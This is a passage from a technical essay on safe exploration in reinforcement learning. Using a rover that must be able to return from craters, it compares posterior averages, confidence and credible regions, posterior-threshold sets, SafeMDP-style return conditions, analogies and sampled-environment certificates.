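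The limit must be above zero because the method learns from violations. With a 10 per cent limit, up to ten of 100 trials may be unsafe. This might be acceptable for wheel slip but not for traps, since the rover would be lost at the first violation and couldn't apply the correction.

### An assumption of calibration in a recent method

The safety proof in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the learned model is well calibrated. In each episode n, the model predicts the next state as μₙ(s, a), with uncertainty σₙ(s, a). The plausible environments are those whose dynamics differ from μₙ by at most βₙ × σₙ for every state and action. The model is well calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − η, the true dynamics lie in this set in every episode. The analysis also assumes a known bound on the norm of the dynamics, and such a bound is difficult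 to find.

The method starts with a cautious policy that is safe in every environment that is plausible under the initial model. Before each action, the agent adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. The estimate includes a penalty proportional to σₙ. If the total reaches the safety budget, the agent switches to the cautious policy. Under the assumptions, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − eta.

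In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues set σₙ to the spread of predictions from an ensemble of neural networks. This spread has no guaranteed coverage, because networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. The method still met the safety constraints in all the simulated tasks, including some with disturbances outside the theory's scope. It also met them in five repetitions on a real remote-controlled race car, while roughly doubling the reward of the cautious policy.

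This is good evidence for the complete controller, but the experiments measured costs, not how often the intervals contained the true dynamics. A cautious starting policy can keep costs low even when the intervals are too narrow. The simulated costs were also averages over 128 runs, and the agent was reset after each episode. The rover has to learn from a single run without resets, which Wendl and colleagues leave to future work.

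### A running check on the belief

A designer can check a belief during the mission by betting against its forecasts. Before each move, the belief assigns a probability p to each possible outcome, and a rival forecaster assigns its own probability q. A score starts at 1, and after each move the software multiplies it by q/p for the outcome that occurred, so the score is the likelihood ratio of the rival to the belief.

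If the belief is right, the average factor on each move is the sum of p × q/p over the outcomes, which is at most 1, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the mission lasts and however often the operator checks. A score above 20 is therefore a good reason to stop exploring and go home, preferably by a route the rover has already driven.

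Suppose the belief gives a 10 per cent chance of wheel slip on each move and the rival gives 20 per cent. Each slip doubles the score, and each move without one multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. After 100 moves, the score is about 85 if there were 20 slips, well above the alarm level, and about 0.03 if there were ten. The rival may update its forecasts during the run, provided that it makes each one before the move. A designer with several rivals can average their scores and keep the same 5 per cent limit.

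The check can easily miss errors about traps. If the belief and the rival differ only about a crater floor the rover hasn't entered, their forecasts match everywhere else and the score stays at 1. If the rover can detect a trap only by trying to leave it, the check can't reveal the error before the rover is stuck.

Surviving can even count in favour of the wrong belief. Suppose the belief puts the chance that a move is fatal at 1 per cent, while the rival correctly puts it at 10 per cent. Each safe move multiplies the score by 0.9/0.99, so ten safe moves lower it from 1 to 0.39. If the next move is fatal, the rover is lost and the score rises tenfold to 3.9, which is still below 20.

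If a fleet makes 80 moves and loses eight rovers, the combined score is about 100,000, and the operator can stop the remaining rovers. But if the records omit the lost rovers' final moves, the 72 safe moves alone give a score of about 0.001, which strongly favours the belief that is causing the losses.

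## Guarantees that must hold in every plausible environment

An average over the belief lets harmless environments make up for a trap. A stricter requirement drops the weights. The designer chooses a set C of plausible environments and asks for a return policy that works in all of them:

there exists a πᵣ such that, for every P in C, q(P) ≥ 1 − b.

Here q(P) is the return probability in environment P, and b is the tolerance from the two-level requirement.

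If C contains the true environment, the real failure probability is at most b. C depends on the data, so it may exclude the true environment when the data are misleading. If this happens with probability at most eta in the true environment, the rover's overall failure probability is at most eta + b. C can still omit the trap if it is too small, and the rover stays at home if C is too large.

### Confidence regions and credible regions

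Petrik and Russell compare two ways of building the set of plausible environments. One is a 95 per cent credible region, which contains at least 95 per cent of the posterior probability. The other is a 95 per cent confidence region, which contains the true environment for at least 95 per cent of data sets, whatever that environment is.

In the earlier camera example, the trap world's posterior probability after a clear photograph is 0.021, so the open world alone is a 95 per cent credible region. The worst case over that region includes no trap, so the rover drives down. In the trap world it does this half of the time, because half of the photographs taken there are clear. For the same reason, a 95 per cent confidence region must include the trap world after a clear photograph, and with that region the rover stays at home.

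For unknown transition probabilities, a standard confidence region contains every distribution within a radius ψ of the observed frequencies, where

ψ = √((2/n) × ln(S × A × 2^S / eta)).

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and n the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. The radius is an L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities and is never more than 2. The factor S × A makes the regions for all state-action pairs hold at the same time, and 2^S covers every possible set of next states.

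Each of the ten attempts to cross the crater's rim had three possible outcomes. With three states, one action and 90 per cent confidence, the radius is ψ = √(0.2 × ln 240), or about 1.05. The rover never slid, but the region still includes slide probabilities of up to half the radius, about 0.52. Reducing the radius to 0.1 takes about 1,100 attempts and lowers that limit to 0.05. With 100 states and four actions, the same radius requires about 15,500 observations of every state-action pair.

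This region is poorly suited to a rare fatal outcome because it bounds all the outcomes together. The rover would need about 27,400 attempts to bring the allowed slide probability down to 1 per cent. A test that counts only slides would need 230 attempts without a slide to give the same bound with the same confidence.

A credible region can be much smaller. Petrik and Russell draw samples from the posterior and find the smallest radius around its mean that leaves out less than eta/(S × A) of the probability. Their other method, RSVF, goes further by protecting only the quantities that the planner uses. It alternates between planning and adjusting the sets until they cover the latest plan, and it can fall back on the credible regions if the alternation never ends. On the rim, if only a slide matters, the posterior from a uniform prior gives probability 0.1/3 to a slide chance above 0.25. The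 limit is therefore 0.25 instead of 0.52, but it depends on the prior.

### How tight and how reliable the bounds were

Petrik and Russell measured how far each method's guaranteed reward fell below the best attainable reward, and how often the guarantee was false, meaning it exceeded the policy's real reward. They used a 95 per cent confidence level, except in the population test, where it was 90 per cent.

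| Test | Prior | Tightness | False guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move to one of five states | Uniform | Credible regions beat confidence regions, and RSVF beat both | RSVF about 5%, the others 0% |
| One move in a stock-keeping problem | Informative | Credible regions much tighter than confidence regions, RSVF tighter still | Almost the same as above |
| RiverSwim, a standard small MDP | Uniform | Credible regions slightly tighter than confidence regions, RSVF much tighter | 0% for all three |
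| Controlling an animal population | Informative | Credible regions tighter than confidence regions, RSVF tighter still | 0% for all three |

In the one-move test, RSVF was wrong exactly as often as the designer allowed, so it gave up no reward unnecessarily. In the complete MDPs, even RSVF was too cautious. Planning with the average transition probabilities gave the tightest estimates in the one-move test but no meaningful protection.

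We can learn little about traps from these results. The one-move tests drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, so the prior was correct by construction. The tests on complete MDPs used the same number of samples from every state, which a rover can't arrange when one state is a crater it may never leave. To make the confidence regions less conservative, Petrik and Russell treated any transition missing from the data as impossible. On the rim, ten attempts without a slide would then rule out a slide, so this step is unsuitable for a return guarantee.

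Much of the caution in complete MDPs comes from choosing the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a drone flying in wind that may push it left or right into an obstacle, but is unlikely to push it both ways. The same problem arises at the earlier fork, where exactly one of the two roads is open and the rover can see from the hill which one. A planner that picks the worst case for each road separately treats both as closed, and so assigns probability zero to a return that is certain in reality.

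### Keeping every environment with enough posterior probability

A set of whole environments avoids this, because each environment specifies both roads together. Bengio and colleagues choose such a set using the posterior, yet their guarantee holds for a fixed true environment. It relies on the true environment's posterior probability rarely falling far below its prior, a fact that Cohen and Hutter also use. The proof tracks the reciprocal of that posterior probability.

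1. Let w be the current posterior probability of the true environment, and let W = 1/w. After an observation z, Bayes' rule changes W to m(z)/(w × P*(z)), where m(z) is the probability of z under the whole belief and P*(z) is its probability in the true environment.
2. To average over z in the true environment, we multiply by P*(z) and add up. P*(z) cancels, which leaves the sum of m(z)/w. The m(z) sum to at most one, so the average is at most 1/w. W therefore never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.
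3. W starts at 1/w₀, where w₀ is the prior probability of the truth. By Ville's inequality, the probability that W ever reaches 1/(eta × w₀) is at most eta.

With probability at least 1 − eta, the posterior probability of the true environment never falls below eta × w₀, where w₀ is its prior probability. The observations don't have to be independent, and the agent may choose them.

Suppose the trap world is real and has prior probability 0.01, so W starts at 100. A clear photograph raises W to 189.1, and a shadow lowers it to 10.9. Each outcome has probability 0.5 in the trap world, so the average value of W is still 100.

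With eta = 0.05, the posterior probability of the trap world stays at or above 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 in at least 95 per cent of cases. Bengio and colleagues rank the environments by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. If α is just below 0.0005, the set contains the true environment at every step with probability at least 0.95. The highest probability of harm in the set is then an upper bound on the true probability for every action the agent might consider.

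For a return guarantee, harm means that the rover fails to get home under its chosen pair of policies. Driving down has a failure probability of 1 in the trap world, so the rover must stay at home until that world drops out of the set. Four clear photographs, if independent, reduce the trap world's posterior probability to 0.00077, and a fifth reduces it to 0.00041. In the trap world, the chance of five clear photographs is about 3 per cent. Even if the rover sees a shadow and keeps taking photographs until the probability is low enough, its total chance of wrongly ruling out the trap world is at most 5 per cent. In the open world, 77 per cent of rovers may drive down after five photographs, and the rest may eventually do so too. Under the average requirement with delta = 0.05, a rover could drive down without taking any photographs, because the trap world's initial probability of 0.01 is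 already below delta.

The limit on the posterior can't be improved much in general. Suppose a better camera misses 5 per cent of traps and never shows a shadow in an open crater. In the trap world, the first photograph is clear with probability 0.05. A clear photograph lowers the posterior probability of that world to 0.000505, which is almost exactly the limit. If later photographs repeat the first, the posterior stays there.

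Combining the same limit with the earlier bound f ≤ delta/w gives a much weaker result. If w is at least 0.0005, the designer would need an average failure probability of at most 0.000025 to keep the true probability within 5 per cent. Bengio and colleagues prove a similar weak bound and point out that it can exceed 1.

When a rover replans, eta still counts only once, because it bounds the probability that the set excludes the true environment at one or more steps. The tolerance b counts once per plan, so if the rover makes K plans, each with a worst-case failure probability of at most b, its total failure probability is at most eta + K × b.

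The designer doesn't know the prior probability of the truth, so has to assume a minimum for it. If α is 0.0005 and the truth's prior probability is only 0.001, eta rises to 0.5. If the prior leaves out the trap world, there is no guarantee. The likelihoods must also be right, because counting repeated frames as independent photographs, for example, can wrongly remove the trap world from the set.

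The method can also keep a rover at home forever, because observations from the rim may never rule out a trap on the crater floor. Computing the set of plausible environments is harder than approximating the posterior, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

### A bandit that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones. A hidden list of the same length determines the arm's average reward, which is the number of positions where both lists have a one. The agent starts by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible hidden lists, and it prefers arms with high expected rewards. Rewards vary randomly around their averages, and the machine explodes if any reward exceeds a threshold. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

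Before each step, a guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a limit. The experiment compared guardrails that use the posterior average, the worst case over the set, or the true probability, and ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

With α close to 0, the cautious rule rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an arm, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as the posterior average. Some settings gave less reward and more explosions than that average, and others gave more reward and fewer explosions.

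The intermediate results are less surprising given that the truth has prior probability 1/1,024. With that prior and eta = 0.05, the theorem requires α below about 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing for α above about 0.001. The hidden lists were also drawn from the agent's own prior, which is the best case for averaging. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the two rules compare when the prior gives the truth too little weight, which is when the cautious rule should help most.

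Even the guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when it permitted a risk of up to 0.1 per step. If the risk is 0.1 at every step, the machine explodes within 25 steps with probability 0.93.

For larger α, the rule usually underestimated the risk of arms whose true probability of exploding was 0.5. It overestimated the risk more often than the theorem requires, but mainly for less dangerous arms. Designers checking a bound should therefore look separately at the actions that could strand the rover.

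### Entering only places that allow return

Other methods replace the belief over environments with an assumption that safety changes gradually from place to place. SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, starts with a set of states known to be safe and connected. It adds a new state only if the state meets three conditions:

- The lower bound on safety at a state already in the set, minus the most that safety can fall over the distance between them, is above the threshold.
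- The agent can reach the new state from the set in one move.
- A path through states that meet the first condition leads from the new state back to the set.

The third condition keeps a rover out of a crater until it has established that it can climb out. With probability at least 1 − eta over the measurement noise, the agent never enters an unsafe state. After finitely many measurements, it has also found every state that any safe method could find at a chosen accuracy.

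In a test on Martian terrain measuring 120 by 70 metres, SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. An explorer without the return condition soon got stuck, and one without the safety condition crossed the edge of a crater. SafeMDP avoided both, but its intervals used the unsupported factor of 2. With eta = 0.05 and the experiment's height and noise settings, the theorem's formula would extend the first interval more than 100 standard deviations to each side. An interval that wide would probably have kept the rover at its starting point.

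Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, keep the three conditions but replace the Gaussian process with a local average of nearby measurements. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, can update this average in constant time, while the cost of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. If all N measurements within distance λ count equally, the error is at most

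L × λ + (σ × √(1 + N)/N) × √(2 ln(2 × S × √(1 + N)/eta)).

L is the Lipschitz constant, σ bounds the noise, and S is the number of states. The bound holds simultaneously for every state and step with probability at least 1 − eta. The second term shrinks with more data, but the first doesn't, because measurements taken a short distance from a state may differ from the value at that state.

In the Mars test, the slope limit was 29 degrees, and the settings were L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and eta = 0.05. After ten nearby measurements, the error bound on the slope's tangent is about 0.15, so the average measured slope must be below about 22 degrees for the square to pass. Unlimited data would raise this limit only to about 25 degrees, and the rover needs a further margin before it enters the next square, so the method leaves some safe ground unexplored.

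Murali and colleagues report that their method had no safety violations, took 0.79 seconds to explore, and certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with one violation, 10.73 seconds, and 674 states for a Gaussian-process method. The 1,979 can't be a count of different squares, because the map has only 40 × 40 = 1,600 and a sixth of them are unsafe. The difference in computing time is easier to interpret, although their method needs more measurements. A difference of one violation is too small to show which method is safer.

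SafeMDP and CoLSAFE-MDP assume that every move takes the rover exactly where it steers. Shinde and colleagues allow random moves with known probabilities. Their algorithm, Safe Stochastic Explorer, starts with a set of candidate states that it classifies as safe. It keeps only those from which the agent has some chance of making progress towards the old safe set and no risk of leaving the candidate set. Removing a state may leave another without a safe way back, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. From every remaining state, the agent can return with probability one, given unlimited time.

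The agent may then attempt a move only if every state where it might end up is in the remaining set. For example, if a rover driving along the rim might slip one square towards the crater, it must be able to return from both that square and the one it was aiming for.

The version for continuous spaces drops the return condition. It is still meant to keep the robot out of unsafe states, but the robot may end up in a safe state that it can't leave.

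### Practising on similar ground

When the transition probabilities are also unknown, the agent needs somewhere safe to learn them. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, illustrate this with a tightrope walker who practises on a rope close to the ground. The designer supplies analogies between state-action pairs. Each analogy matches the possible results of one pair to those of another and bounds the L1 distance between their probabilities.

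A rover could use this to practise climbing a short slope near home before it enters a crater with the same soil. Before it relies on a move, it has to know every state where the move might end. No finite number of attempts can rule out an outcome of arbitrarily small probability, so Roderick and colleagues assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least τ, where τ is known. If τ is 0.05, the chance of not seeing a given possible outcome in 90 attempts is below 1 per cent. If τ is 0.001, it takes about 4,600 attempts to bring that chance down to 1 per cent.

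The analogies have to be close for the same reason. If an outcome is possible for one move but impossible for its analogue, the L1 distance between the two moves is at least τ. Roderick and colleagues assume that every step of a way back has an analogue in the current safe set within τ/4, so the two moves have matching possible outcomes.

The algorithm plans optimistically for reward but follows the plan only if all of it lies in the safe set. Otherwise, it takes actions that would help establish whether the plan is safe. With probability at least 1 − eta, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and the number of steps on which it does much worse than the best safe policy is limited.

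These assumptions are demanding because the agent must know in advance which actions are immediately dangerous, and it must start in a safe set within which it can move freely. The assumptions can also be false. If the soil in the crater is softer than on the practice slope, the analogy between them fails, and more practice only makes the rover more certain of a wrong answer. If an axle breaks once in a thousand moves, the probability of a break is below an assumed minimum of 0.01.

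### Learning a guarantee from sampled environments

A designer with access to many environments can avoid both a prior and smoothness assumptions. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) divide a random sample of environments into a training set and a verification set. They learn one policy from the training set and measure the policy's performance on the verification set. If they measure performance by return probability, the result guarantees with confidence 1 − eta that at most a fraction a of new environments have a return probability below 1 − b.

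This is the two-level requirement with the real distribution of environments in place of the belief. The designer doesn't need to know that distribution, but the mission's environment must also come from it.

The method doesn't require the transition probabilities of the sampled environments either. It estimates an interval for each probability from recorded runs and computes the policy's worst return probability within those intervals. Some intervals may not contain the true probability, so the final guarantee has to allow for these errors as well as for the limited number of sampled environments.

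If the return probabilities are known exactly, 299 verification environments that all pass give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, as in the earlier trials. If each computed lower bound instead has a 0.0001 chance of being wrong, the confidence falls to about 92 per cent by Boole's inequality. Schnitzer and colleagues prove a more general guarantee that covers both the error from sampling environments and the error in the bounds. Their result also lets the designer discard the worst few environments, which raises the guaranteed return probability but increases the share of environments in which it may not hold.

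The standard version of the method assumes that the same transitions are possible in every environment, although their probabilities may differ. This assumption needs particular care when there are traps. It fails if the rover can climb a slope in one crater but not in another. Schnitzer and colleagues describe a way to drop the assumption by estimating performance without estimating the model, for example by counting how many complete runs bring the rover home.

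The recorded runs must include failures, so the designer needs a simulator or rovers that can be lost. Rickard and colleagues use the same samples to find a policy and to certify it, which reduces the number of environments needed, but they assume that each sampled environment is fully known.

### Comparing the guarantees

The table compares these methods with the average over the belief. The three failures are a prior with the wrong weights, a trap missing from the model, and a posterior that is too confident.

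| Guarantee | What the probability ranges over | Assumptions | Failures it withstands | Cost in exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the belief | Environments in the posterior, and chance | Right prior, complete model class, exact inference | None | Low |
| Worst case over a credible region | Environments in the posterior | The same | None, because the region can omit an unlikely trap | Moderate |
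| Worst case over a confidence region | Data sets from the true environment | Complete list of states, independent observations | Wrong prior and overconfidence; a missing transition, but not a missing state variable | Very high, especially for rare outcomes |
| Worst case over high-posterior environments (Bengio and colleagues) | Data sets from the true environment | A minimum prior probability for the truth, correct likelihoods | Wrong prior, down to that minimum | High; the rover may never try an action whose danger it can't check beforehand |
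| SafeMDP and CoLSAFE-MDP | Measurement noise | Safe start, known deterministic moves, known limits on smoothness and noise | Wrong prior and overconfidence, if the limits are right | High; ground near the safety threshold stays unexplored |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, discrete version | Measurement noise | Safe start, known transition probabilities, known smoothness | The same, if its intervals are valid | Higher, because every possible landing place must allow return |
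| Analogies (Roderick and colleagues) | Outcomes of the agent's moves | Safe start, known immediate dangers, correct analogies, known minimum transition probability | Wrong prior and overconfidence | Many practice moves |
| Sampled environments (Schnitzer and colleagues) | Sampled environments and runs, then a new environment | Random sample from the mission's own population | Wrong prior and overconfidence; a missing trap only if the samples include it and the model or test can register it | Many environments, with losses in some of them |
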